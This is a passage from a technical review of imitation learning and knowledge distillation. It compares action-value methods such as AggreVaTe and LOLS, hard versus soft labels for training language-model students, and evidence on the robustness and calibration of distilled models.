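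The action values have to be right in the states the student reaches, not just those the expert usually visits. The student also has to act greedily, because sampling from a softmax of those values loses some reward wherever the expert was already right.

The improvement is only one step deep, because every action value assumes that the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the walker can reach work in 20 minutes by the main road, or cross a bridge in 5 minutes and come to a fork. One street from the fork takes 10 more minutes and the other takes 30, and the walker always takes the longer one out of habit. The walker's action values therefore put the bridge route at 35 minutes, so the student takes the main road. But the student would have taken the shorter street at the fork and arrived after 15 minutes. A second round, with the student as the new expert, would find this route. Repeating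 the procedure is called policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

### AggreVaTe: try an action and let the expert finish

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, turned the idea into an algorithm called AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate". It extends DAgger, and it uses costs instead of rewards, so lower is better:

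1. Let the current student perform the task up to a randomly chosen decision. In the first round, the expert does this part too.
2. Try an action there, for instance one picked at random.
3. Hand control to the expert until the end of the run, and record the total cost from the tried action onwards.
4. Add the state, time, action and cost to all the earlier records, and train a new student to choose low-cost actions.
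5. Repeat, and keep the student that does best in validation.

Ross and Bagnell motivate this with the example of a car near a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert driver equally, so a student that drives straight off the cliff could score well, because the expert's choice from then on is to go straight, which is easy to imitate. Recording costs prevents this, since going over the edge has a high cost however well the student agrees with the expert on the way down.

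In step 4, the student can learn to predict how many points each action will lose, then take the action with the lowest prediction. The guarantee for this version is loose. With 4 actions, 100 decisions and at most 1 point lost per decision, it allows a loss of up to 40 points when predictions are typically off by 0.1. Small prediction errors can reverse the ranking of two actions, which is also why Atari students trained with squared error did badly.

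With enough rounds and data, AggreVaTe finds a student that satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi^e)-H\,\varepsilon$$

when J is again a reward. Whether this promises a student better than the expert depends on the definition of ε. In their theorem, Ross and Bagnell compare the best available student with the best action in each state. That gap is never negative, so the theorem promises only a student nearly as good as the expert. An earlier line of their proof uses the expert's own value as the comparison, and Cheng and Boots define ε that way. Their ε is negative if some available policy beats the expert, by the expert's action values, on average over the states that training visited. In the grid example it is −0.04, the average of −0.08 and 0, and multiplying by the two decisions recovers the gain of 0.08.

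Cheng and Boots also show that DAgger is the special case in which the cost is disagreement with the expert. No policy disagrees with the expert less than the expert itself does, so DAgger's error term can't be negative.

Later rounds don't always produce better students. In one of Cheng and Boots's examples, the student makes two decisions and uses the same number as its action in both. The next state is ten times the first action, and the cost is the squared difference between that state and the second action. Choosing 0 gives zero cost. But each round trains the student to match the average state that earlier students reached, so if the first student picks 1, the next three pick 10, 55 and 220, and the cost rises from 81 to about 3.9 million. Using validation to select the best student would at least return the first one. Cheng and Boots show that regularisation can make the sequence of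 students converge.

### When the expert is the wrong one to finish

The walker's habit at the fork makes the bridge look worse than it is for the student. It is more dangerous when the expert's habits make an option look better than it is for the student. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the ridge quickly and without trouble, so its action values favour that road. If the student can't learn to drive the ridge, training on those values will still lead it to take that road and fall off.

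In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) introduce LOLS, an algorithm that randomly chooses whether the expert or the current student finishes the run after the tried action. They prove that if training goes well, the student ends up either much better than the expert, or about as good and close to locally optimal, meaning that changing any one of its decisions would hardly help.

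They tested this on parsing, with three experts of different quality. The optimal expert always chose the action leading to the best parse still reachable. The suboptimal expert chose the right action when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, and the bad expert always chose arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words that the student attached to the right parent word.

| Expert | Expert finishes | Coin toss | Student finishes |
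|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Letting a bad expert finish every run lowered the score by about 15 points, and tossing a coin between the expert and the student recovered nearly all of those points. The student could still learn because each run's loss was measured against the correct parse rather than set by the expert. The expert is not used in the last column, so the 0.7-point spread there roughly indicates the noise. It is less clear why tossing a coin between the student and an arbitrary expert beat using the student alone by 1.9 points.

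LOLS may not reach a local optimum quickly. Chang and colleagues construct problems in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the horizon to get there. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models and replaces the coin toss with a schedule, training with AggreVaTe for a set number of rounds and then switching to reinforcement learning.

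Another remedy is to look further ahead before relying on the expert. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, train the student to maximize its total reward over the next k decisions plus the expert's estimated value of the state it ends in. With k = 1 this is AggreVaTe's objective, and with unlimited k it is ordinary reinforcement learning. At k = 2, the walker's student would find the route over the bridge.

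Their theory measures how far the student can fall short of the best possible policy when the value estimates are off by ε. Let γ be the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. Up to constant factors, the shortfall can reach εγ/(1 − γ) with one-step lookahead, but is at most εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ) with k steps. If γ is 0.99, these values are 99ε for one step, 9.5ε for ten and 1.5ε for fifty.

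Sun and colleagues estimated the expert's values from recorded expert runs alone and repeated each test with 25 random seeds. On four simulated tasks with continuous actions, the one-step student learned very little because the estimates were poor. Good performance required looking ahead over about 20% to 30% of the full horizon. With that much lookahead, much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, and the expert's values mainly speed it up.

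With several experts, the student can use whichever would do best from each state. Suppose two people are walking from home to work, and one knows the streets near home while the other knows those near work. From the halfway point, the first would take 30 minutes to reach work and the second 15, so the halfway point counts as 15 minutes from work. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) calls this value the "max-aggregated baseline". In theory, one step of improvement on it gives a policy at least as good as every expert in every state. The paper's algorithm, MAMBA, is designed to compete with this baseline. According to *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), MAMBA needs a lot of data and isn't robust when all the experts are poor. The 2023 paper's method adds the student itself to the set of experts, so the student can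 keep improving on its own performance.

### The price of an action value

A DAgger run yields a label for every state the student visits, but an AggreVaTe run yields only one label, because scoring an action requires the expert to play out the rest of the task. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result.

Scoring later consequences takes far more simulation on the power grid. Hassouna and colleagues' expert scores 2,030 actions by simulating one step for each. Playing every action out to the end of a week-long scenario would take up to 2,016 steps each, or about 4.1 million in all, to label one state. The simulator would also have to return to exactly the same state before each action. An engineer can't reset a real grid this way, so they could try only one action each time a state occurred, and some of those trials would be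 dangerous.

Chance events make the recorded totals vary from run to run. Suppose each total in the two-decision example has a standard deviation of 0.1. The true difference between the rewirings is 0.08, so comparing one run of each ranks them wrongly about 29% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each reduces this to about 4%.

A long list of actions makes the problem worse, because the highest estimate is often high by chance. If 2,030 actions were equally good and each were estimated from one noisy run, the highest estimate would typically be too high by about 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.34. Training on many similar states averages out some of this noise.

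Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, study training in which each round's student must come from a fixed set of policies. For any horizon of three or more decisions, they construct a task in which the average gap to the best policy in the set, measured on the states visited in training, never shrinks to zero, whether the labels are the expert's actions or its action values. Their remedy is to let the student be a mixture of policies from the set.

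### Moving towards a better expert without action values

All these methods need a measure of cost or reward, but some experts supply only action probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that even when such an expert earns more reward than the student, whether a small training step towards copying it helps depends on the loss. In the paper's main setting, a language model answers a question, and the expert is a copy of the model that also sees feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution.

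Their counterexample has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The expert earns more on average than the student, even though it takes the worst action more often. The lower rows of the table show how much each probability and the average reward change per unit of step size, for a very small step.

| | Best action | Middle action | Worst action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
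| Expert | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Reverse KL, natural gradient | +0.128 | −0.643 | +0.515 | −0.194 |
| Forward cross-entropy, natural gradient | +0.250 | −0.400 | +0.150 | +0.050 |
| Forward cross-entropy, ordinary gradient | +0.017 | −0.138 | +0.121 | −0.052 |

A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, not the network's parameters. With reverse KL, such a step of size η changes the student's probability q(a) by

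$$-\eta\,q(a)\left[\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}-D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

where p is the expert's distribution. The student takes the middle action far more often than the expert does, so the step cuts it sharply. Most of the freed probability goes to the worst action, because the factor q(a) favours actions the student already takes often. The best action starts at only 5% and gains little. The student's average reward falls, although the expert's is higher.

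With forward cross-entropy, the change is η(p(a) − q(a)), a small step straight towards the expert. This also makes the worst action more likely, but it raises the best action's probability by more. If the expert's average reward exceeds the student's by Δ, the student's rises by about ηΔ. The proof assumes a fixed distribution of states, small steps and a student flexible enough to move towards the expert in every state.

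The guarantee depends on both the natural gradient and the loss. In the last row of the table, an ordinary gradient step on the student's logits, again with forward cross-entropy, lowers the reward. DistIL, the algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues ran, uses a practical approximation that limits how far the policy moves per update, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

Both losses are lowest when the student matches the expert. In the three-action example, training to the end would bring the student to 0.325 with either loss. The choice of loss matters if training stops early or the student can't match the expert. The guaranteed gain disappears once the student has caught up, so it doesn't take the student past a fixed expert. In self-distillation, the expert can stay ahead because it improves along with the student and still receives the extra feedback.

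DistIL also adjusts earlier decisions according to how much the student and expert disagree later in the run. Agrawal and colleagues support this with a two-step example in which the student can't match the expert after one of three first actions. Counting later disagreement lowers that action's probability from 1/3 to 1/5, and the average reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5. But this example rewards one of the other two actions. If it rewarded the action the student learns to avoid, the same training would lower the average reward from 1/3 to 1/5. Disagreement with the expert doesn't measure lost reward, and Ross and Bagnell's cliff example shows the danger of treating the two as the same.

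DistIL did better than a reverse-KL method called SDPO on most tests. After five hours of training on science questions, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO. On programming problems, the scores were 48.2% and 46.7%. The two methods differ in both the loss and the treatment of earlier decisions. In a separate test on one science subject, forward cross-entropy alone did worse than full DistIL, so the change in loss doesn't explain all of the improvement.

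Nor does forward cross-entropy always win: reverse KL did better in Sriraman and colleagues' addition task with a clean expert.

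## When do hard labels work as well as soft ones, or better?

Hard labels can match soft labels when training data is plentiful or when most states have only one acceptable action. With limited data, hard labels occasionally work better, and a mixture of the two often works better than either alone. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the state is the text so far (the prefix), the action is the next token, and the hard labels are usually sampled labels.

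### Hard, soft and mixed labels compared

Wang and colleagues trained small language models on answers written by larger ones. In the general-reasoning experiments, the expert answered about 66,000 questions and instructions, and the student trained on the answers for two epochs. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning for one pair of models from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

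| Training | Llama, 8 billion to 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion to 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.40 | 44.39 |
| Hard labels | 16.42 | 52.45 |
| Soft labels | 23.25 | 51.87 |
| Mixture, fixed weights | 24.23 | 53.56 |
| Mixture, weights set by the expert's confidence | 24.90 | 53.78 |
| Mixture, weights set by the expert's entropy | 25.23 | 54.34 |
| Mixture, soft weight rising during training | 25.67 | 53.59 |
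| Mixture with an extra penalty | 26.27 | 55.16 |
| The expert itself | 57.58 | 66.31 |

Soft labels did much better than hard labels with Llama, and hard labels did slightly better with Qwen. Soft labels did better in seven of the nine pairs tested. The only other pair where hard labels did better was a coding pair, by 54.2 to 53.1. The Llama gap is less informative than it looks, because the hard-label student scored only 22.5% and 24.0% on the two of its four tests that are multiple choice. Those tests have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. This student had either learned very little or often failed to give its answer in the required format.

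Mixtures of hard and soft labels did better than either kind alone. The highest-scoring version also penalises certain patterns in the student's logits, so the fixed-weight mixture is a cleaner test of mixing. The fixed-weight mixture beat soft labels by 1.0 points with Llama and 1.7 with Qwen.

The mixed loss is λ times the soft-label loss plus 1 − λ times the hard-label loss. With forward KL, this is equivalent to training on a single mixed label,

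$$\lambda\,p+(1-\lambda)\,e$$

where p is the expert's distribution and e puts all its probability on the sampled token. Llama's fixed mixture used λ = 0.95. If the expert gives four tokens 0.25 each, the sampled one rises to 0.2875 and the others fall to 0.2375, so the mixture is really a soft label with a small boost for one token. One of the coding mixtures used λ = 0.1, which is mostly a hard label.

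### Exact steps and flexible steps

The mixtures didn't win by copying the expert more closely on its own text. Adding hard labels made that fit worse. What improved was exposure bias, the language-model form of distribution shift. Wang and colleagues measure it as

$$\mathrm{EB}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{student}}[D(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}[D(s)]$$

where D(s) is the KL divergence between expert and student at prefix s. The first term is the student's error on prefixes it wrote itself, and the second is its error on the expert's prefixes. Hard labels raised the second term but lowered exposure bias by more, so the student's error on its own text fell.

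The paper explains this by dividing the steps in a text into two kinds. At some steps, called "bridges", the next token must be exact. Writing a minus sign instead of a plus, for example, ruins the rest of a calculation. At other steps, called "gardens", several tokens will do, such as "great" or "excellent" in a friendly reply. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability, which suits bridges, while soft labels preserve the variety that gardens allow.

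Small differences in confidence compound over a long sequence in which every token must be exactly right. A student that samples its tokens gets 50 in a row right about 61% of the time if it gives each right token a probability of 0.99, but only about 22% of the time if that probability is 0.97.

To measure how risky a token is, Wang and colleagues imagine forcing the expert to write token a after prefix s and then letting it continue normally. Let Q(s, a) be the student's expected total loss on the text that follows. The risk is

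$$\kappa(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b p(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)$$

which is the extra loss compared with letting the expert pick its own token. A step counts as exact if the risks of all its possible tokens add up to more than some threshold.

They then prove an upper limit on exposure bias with two terms, both averaged over the expert's text. The first adds up the gaps between the student's and the expert's probabilities, weighting each gap by the token's risk. The second is a constant times the square of the total gap. Small errors on harmless tokens therefore raise the limit much less than the same errors on risky ones.

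Computing the risk for a real language model would take far too many continuations, so the practical rules use the expert's probabilities as a guide. The confidence rule sets the soft weight λ to one minus the expert's highest probability. The entropy rule sets λ to the entropy of the expert's distribution divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The table applies both rules to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

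| Expert's probabilities | Soft weight, confidence rule | Soft weight, entropy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Four tokens at 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

As written, the entropy rule gives hard labels most of the weight even at a flexible step. It would take 316 equally likely tokens to bring the soft weight up to one half. Both rules also give hard labels the most weight where the expert is most confident, whether or not the expert is right.

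### Why the same target gives different students

A problem with this explanation is that the mixtures have the same average target as sampled labels and soft labels, because the weights depend on the expert's probabilities and not on which token was drawn. Under the confidence rule, a step with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 gives the first token a mixed label of 0.9996 when the expert draws it and 0.0196 when it doesn't, which still averages 0.98 over many draws. With enough data and capacity, all three kinds of training would therefore produce a perfect copy of the expert, which has no exposure bias.

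Finite data and limited capacity must therefore explain the whole difference between hard and soft labels. A long prefix almost never occurs twice in the training text, so each step comes with one sampled token. A student that sees this token in every epoch can learn to give it a probability above 0.98. At an exact step, the sampled token is usually the right one, so this overconfidence is mostly harmless and may help. But at a flexible step, the student learns to favour an arbitrary option. Wang and colleagues found that hard labels gave the sharpest distributions, soft labels gave the flattest, and mixtures fell in between.

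Limited capacity may also make a soft-label student too uncertain. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned an expert with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages, then trained a student with 1.4 billion on the same passages with the expert's soft labels. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. The expert and a small model trained directly on the text had both memorised 696 passages that the soft-label student had not. On these passages, the directly trained model gave the correct text a high probability, while the student spread its probability more widely. Borkar and colleagues think soft labels let a student stay uncertain when it can't match a larger expert's confidence. This uncertainty helps avoid memorisation, but it could cause errors at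 a step where only one token is right.

The proof that mixing hard and soft labels helps assumes these effects instead of deriving them. It assumes, among other things, that the hard-label student nearly reproduces its sampled tokens and that the soft-label student is underconfident at exact steps, so it's not surprising that some mixture does better.

The proof of the upper limit assumes that no token has a negative risk, but by definition the risks average to zero under the expert's probabilities, so they can all be non-negative only if they are all zero. For example, if the expert gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the later losses are 1 and 11, the average loss is 2 and the risks are −1 and +9. Using absolute values repairs the inequality, but a token can then count as "risky" because the student does better than usual after it. The risk also measures disagreement with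 the expert, not wrong answers, so a token that leads to a false but easily imitated conclusion looks safe.

The limit is also too loose to predict anything about a real model. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the constant in the second term is at least 5 × 10¹³ times the largest possible loss at one step. It is better to treat the theory as a suggestion about what to test, and to judge it by the experiments.

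### How well the experiments support the account

Wang and colleagues built three artificial languages, imitating dialogue, mathematics and code, in which they could calculate every risk exactly. As predicted, hard labels did better in the riskiest fifth of states, and soft labels did better in the least risky fifth. The table shows overall exposure bias (lower is better).

| Language | Hard labels | Soft labels | Mixture |
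|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.064 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| Mathematics | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Code | 0.0281 | 0.0821 | 0.0280 |

Hard labels alone account for most of the reduction, and for practically all of it in code. The expert's confidence also had rank correlations above 0.95 with the exact risk. But the researchers had scripted the expert to be confident at the important steps and undecided at the flexible ones, so these correlations are weak evidence that confidence is a good guide in real text.

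With the real Qwen pair, reversing the rules removed the benefit. The confidence rule's score fell from 53.8 to 51.8 and the entropy rule's from 54.3 to 51.1, while soft labels alone scored 51.9. If reversing a rule means swapping the two weights, these drops are weaker evidence than they seem that hard labels have to go to the right steps, because the swap also changes how much each kind of label is used overall. The entropy rule uses hard labels almost everywhere, so its reverse is nearly pure soft-label training and should score close to soft labels alone. Shuffling the weights among the steps would be a fairer test, because it would keep the average the same.

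Another control weakens the case for hard labels specifically. Adding an entropy term to the soft-label loss, with the same rule at every step, raised the Qwen student to 54.5 without any hard labels. The best mixture reached 55.2, so the entropy term achieved about four fifths of the mixture's gain. On the Qwen coding pair, both scored 55.0. With Llama, the entropy term achieved two thirds of the mixture's gain.

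The best support for the exposure-bias part of the account comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student trains partly on its own text. If hard labels help by reducing exposure bias, they should help less there. In the three settings with full results, adding hard labels gained 0.3 to 0.7 points with on-policy training and 1.2 to 3.0 points without it. On-policy training with soft labels alone beat the ordinary mixture in three of four settings, but each training step took 148 seconds, compared with 15 for the mixture.

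Sampling from the soft-label student at a lower temperature would also concentrate probability, without changing the training. The controls all change the training, so they don't rule out that this would work as well as hard labels. Lower temperature can't account for all of the hard labels' advantage, because the coding tests used greedy decoding and hard labels still won on one coding pair. But it may account for their advantage on the general-reasoning tests.

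### Fresh labels from a few annotators

Hard labels also did slightly better than soft ones in an image-classification study, possibly for a related reason. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used the CIFAR-10H photographs and simulated cheaper data sets by drawing only a few votes per image. The soft label was the average of those votes. One hard-label method drew a new vote from them for each epoch, and another cycled through them in a fixed order. The table gives the log loss on held-out images, measured against the full distribution of human votes (lower is better).

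| Votes per image | Averaged soft label | Fresh draw each epoch | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

The hard labels contain no more information than the averaged label, since both come from the same votes. If 90% of people would call an image a cat, five votes are unanimous 59% of the time, and the two kinds of label are then identical. The gain therefore has to come from images with split votes. On those images the hard label keeps changing during training, which makes it harder to memorise. The averaged label, perhaps 0.8 and 0.2, stays the same for 200 epochs, so the network can fit it exactly even though five votes give a poor estimate of how people in general would label the image.

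Two further results fit this explanation. Cycling through the labels in a fixed order worked as well as drawing them at random, so the labels have to change but needn't be random. When the researchers drew labels from the full distributions but kept each draw for longer, the loss rose from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.546 with one every five epochs and 0.669 with one every 50.

The evidence is only suggestive. Each comparison used five training runs, too few for any single result to remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, although more information shouldn't hurt, so unexplained variation between conditions is about as large as the gains. With every vote available, fresh draws and soft labels were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.505 and 0.510. Training on the majority vote alone, which is equivalent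 to a chosen-action label, did much worse, at 0.728.

For language models, this suggests having the expert write new answers for each epoch. Most distillation projects reuse one set of answers because running a large expert is expensive, and reuse is closer to the condition that did worst here.

### When hard labels are the sensible choice

When only one action is acceptable, a soft label adds little. At a step with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, sampling a hard label adds a gradient variance of only 0.04, compared with 0.75 for four equally likely tokens. Training with hard labels is also faster. In Wang and colleagues' Qwen experiment, a training step took 8.3 seconds with hard labels and 14.1 seconds with soft ones, because soft labels require the expert's probabilities.

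An engineer can also make the expert's text more predictable by sampling it at a lower temperature. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) tested this with three models of 1.7 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters. The largest stood in for the true distribution of text, the middle one learned from it and acted as the expert, and the smallest was the student. Lowering the expert's temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the average log-probability that the largest model gave to the student's text from −4.5 to −0.8. The average log-probability that the student gave to the largest model's text fell from −4.05 to −4.35. The student wrote more probable text but covered less of the variety in the largest model's text. That is a good trade for a task with one right answer, although dull or repetitive text can also score well on the first measure.

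Chosen-action labels are safer when the expert's scores for rarely tried actions are unreliable. Suppose the best action on the grid scores 0.12 and another has a true score of 0.02, but the expert has hardly ever tried the second action and estimates its score at 0.11. At a temperature of 0.01, the soft label gives the bad action a probability of 0.269 instead of about 0.00005. The chosen-action label is unaffected as long as the estimate stays below 0.12. Sampled labels will still include the bad action too often, because they are drawn from the mistaken probabilities.

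Some commercial models return only text, so a student has to learn from hard labels, but this can still work well. Borkar and colleagues trained a second student on text that their expert generated by greedy decoding. This student predicted the last word of a passage correctly 56.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for a model of the same size trained on the original text. It memorised 0.07% of passages overall, no more than the soft-label student. However, it reproduced 50 passages that the expert had memorised and the directly trained small model had not, while the soft-label student reproduced 18. Hard labels seem to pass on more of what is specific to the expert, though these are small numbers out of a million passages.

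Storage is the other practical limit. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, estimate that full soft labels for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. One hard label per token would take about two terabytes. Storing only the expert's most probable tokens saves space but biases the student. If the stored tokens have a total probability of 0.8, the student learns to overestimate each by a quarter, so it gives a token at 0.4 a probability of 0.5. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), keeping the top 128 of 32,768 tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11.

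A better compromise is to store several sampled labels for each prefix. Anshumann and colleagues drew from the expert's distribution until they had about 12 different tokens on average, and used the frequencies as the label. They tested this on a student with 300 million parameters:

| Training target | Loss after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| The real next token only | 2.81 |
| The expert's 12 most probable tokens | 2.87 |
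| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 |
| The expert's full distribution | 2.75 |

Training on the expert's 12 most probable tokens worked worse than training without an expert, while training on sampled tokens matched training on the full distribution. After 100 billion tokens, training on the real next token had caught up, and all three methods that the researchers ran for that long had a loss of 2.48. The students trained with the expert's help still scored slightly higher on other language tests, at 46.2 compared with 45.0.

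## Do soft labels make a student more robust, or pass on hidden faults?

Calling a student robust can mean that it copes with unfamiliar states, that it resists an attacker who alters its inputs, or that its confidence matches how often it is right. Soft labels have the best record on confidence, but only when the expert's probabilities are good. There is little evidence that soft labels alone help with unfamiliar states, and the best-known claim that they stop attackers was wrong. A soft label also reveals more about the expert than a hard label does, including faults that never appear in the expert's actions.

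### Unfamiliar states

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested students in environments missing from their training. In one task, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target, and its shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around that target. The students trained with the shoulder in a few evenly spaced positions. Under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks and an expert that is optimal in the training environments, a student's shortfall from the best policy satisfies

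$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le C\left(c_1\kappa+\frac{c_2}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

Here N is the number of separately trained students whose outputs are averaged, κ measures how far a test environment can be from the nearest training environment, and C, c₁ and c₂ are constants. With m shoulder positions, κ equals 2 sin(90°/m).

| Shoulder positions in training | κ | Students averaged | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
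| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |

All these students scored about 1.17 in the positions they had trained on. Training on eight positions instead of four helped more than averaging a hundred students. The labels were the expert's actions, so neither gain came from soft labels.

The researchers used soft labels in Four Rooms, a small maze. The expert scored 0.92 on training layouts and 0.74 on new ones, where 1 means always reaching the goal. Ten students, trained on the expert's probabilities from varied starting points and averaged together, did significantly better than the expert on new layouts. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many steps as training the expert.

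Soft labels clearly outperformed behaviour cloning when half the training states came from a program that explored the maze without seeking the goal. The soft-label students learned the expert's probabilities in all the training states, while the cloned students also copied the explorer's aimless moves. But the expert's top choice would also have been a sensible label in the explorer's states. The result therefore supports asking the expert about more states, whether it gives hard or soft labels. The protection from the power-grid agent's line-failure check likewise comes from extra simulation rather than from the labels.

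### Deliberate perturbation

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. This defence trains a student on soft labels at a high temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 when the student is used. In their tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5%.

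Eight months later, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the defence only disabled the standard attack. Training at a high temperature makes the student's logits very large. If the top two logits differ by 5 after division by a temperature of 20, the logits themselves differ by 100. At a temperature of 1, the second class then has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and an attack that uses the gradient of the probabilities has almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by 20 brings the probability back to 0.7% and restores a usable gradient, without changing the network's answers.

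With this correction and two other small changes, the attack made the network output a class of the attacker's choice for 96.4% of handwritten digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. A second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

*Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that policies trained with a special distillation loss resisted attacks better than those trained by other methods on five Atari games. This isn't evidence for ordinary soft labels, because the loss discards the expert's ranking of the actions it didn't choose. Like label smoothing, it favours the chosen action and spreads the remaining probability as evenly as possible. The loss also penalises the student if small changes in the input have a large effect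 on its outputs, which could explain the gain by itself.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

The evidence is better where people disagree about the right answer. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on either the majority vote or the full distribution of human votes. They used the ChaosNLI language puzzles, a set of texts that people rated for politeness, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many that people disagree about. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Divergence is the KL divergence from the human votes, so lower is better.

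| Data | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | Divergence, hard | Divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Soft labels improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI, but they brought the probabilities closer to human judgement on all three datasets. They reduced divergence by 32% on the photographs and by 13% and 16% on the other two, an average of about 20%. The paper mistakenly reports the 32% as the average.

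The soft-label students were also more uncertain where people disagreed more. On the photographs, the correlation between the student's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.35 to 0.49. On ChaosNLI it rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low.

Some of this improvement is built into the comparison, because soft-label training minimises the same divergence that the test measures. Softening the hard-label students' outputs with a temperature after training might narrow the gap.

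A soft label can also make a student overconfident if the expert has information during training that the student won't have in use. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in on-policy distillation of language models, which raised accuracy but left the students severely overconfident. For example, an expert given the solution to a problem may rightly assign its answer 99% confidence. A student that learns to report 99% but solves only 60% of such problems is badly calibrated. To correct this, the researchers estimate how often the student's own attempts succeed and train it to report that figure instead.

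### Students that exaggerate their expert

Students don't reproduce the expert's confidence exactly, even when they have the capacity to. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared the probabilities that student and expert gave to the expert's top class on individual examples in more than 20 image and language settings. On images, the student was often even less confident than the expert when the expert was unsure. In most of the language tasks, the student was even more confident than the expert when the expert was confident. This happened even when the two had the same architecture, and often on examples the student had trained on.

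The researchers trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, which learns strong patterns before weak ones. In linear regression, training for time t learns a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with strength λ. Suppose one pattern has strength 1 and another 0.1, and the expert trains until t = 3. It learns 95% of the strong pattern and 26% of the weak one. A student trained on the expert's outputs for the same time learns those same shares of what the expert learned, which leaves it with 90% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one. If the expert had instead stopped early, at 90% of the strong pattern, it would have learned 21% of the weak one. Distillation therefore shifts the student further towards the strong pattern than early stopping would.

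This shift helps if the weak patterns are mostly noise, and Nagarajan and colleagues use it to explain why a student can exaggerate its expert's confidence and still be more accurate. It would do harm if the student needed a weak pattern to recognize an uncommon kind of case.

### Average gains and the worst classes

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found accuracy losses of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Distilling a 34-layer network into another of the same size raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over ordinary training, but lowered average accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Across six combinations of network sizes, the drop in accuracy on the ten worst classes ranged from 0.4 to 3.8 points.

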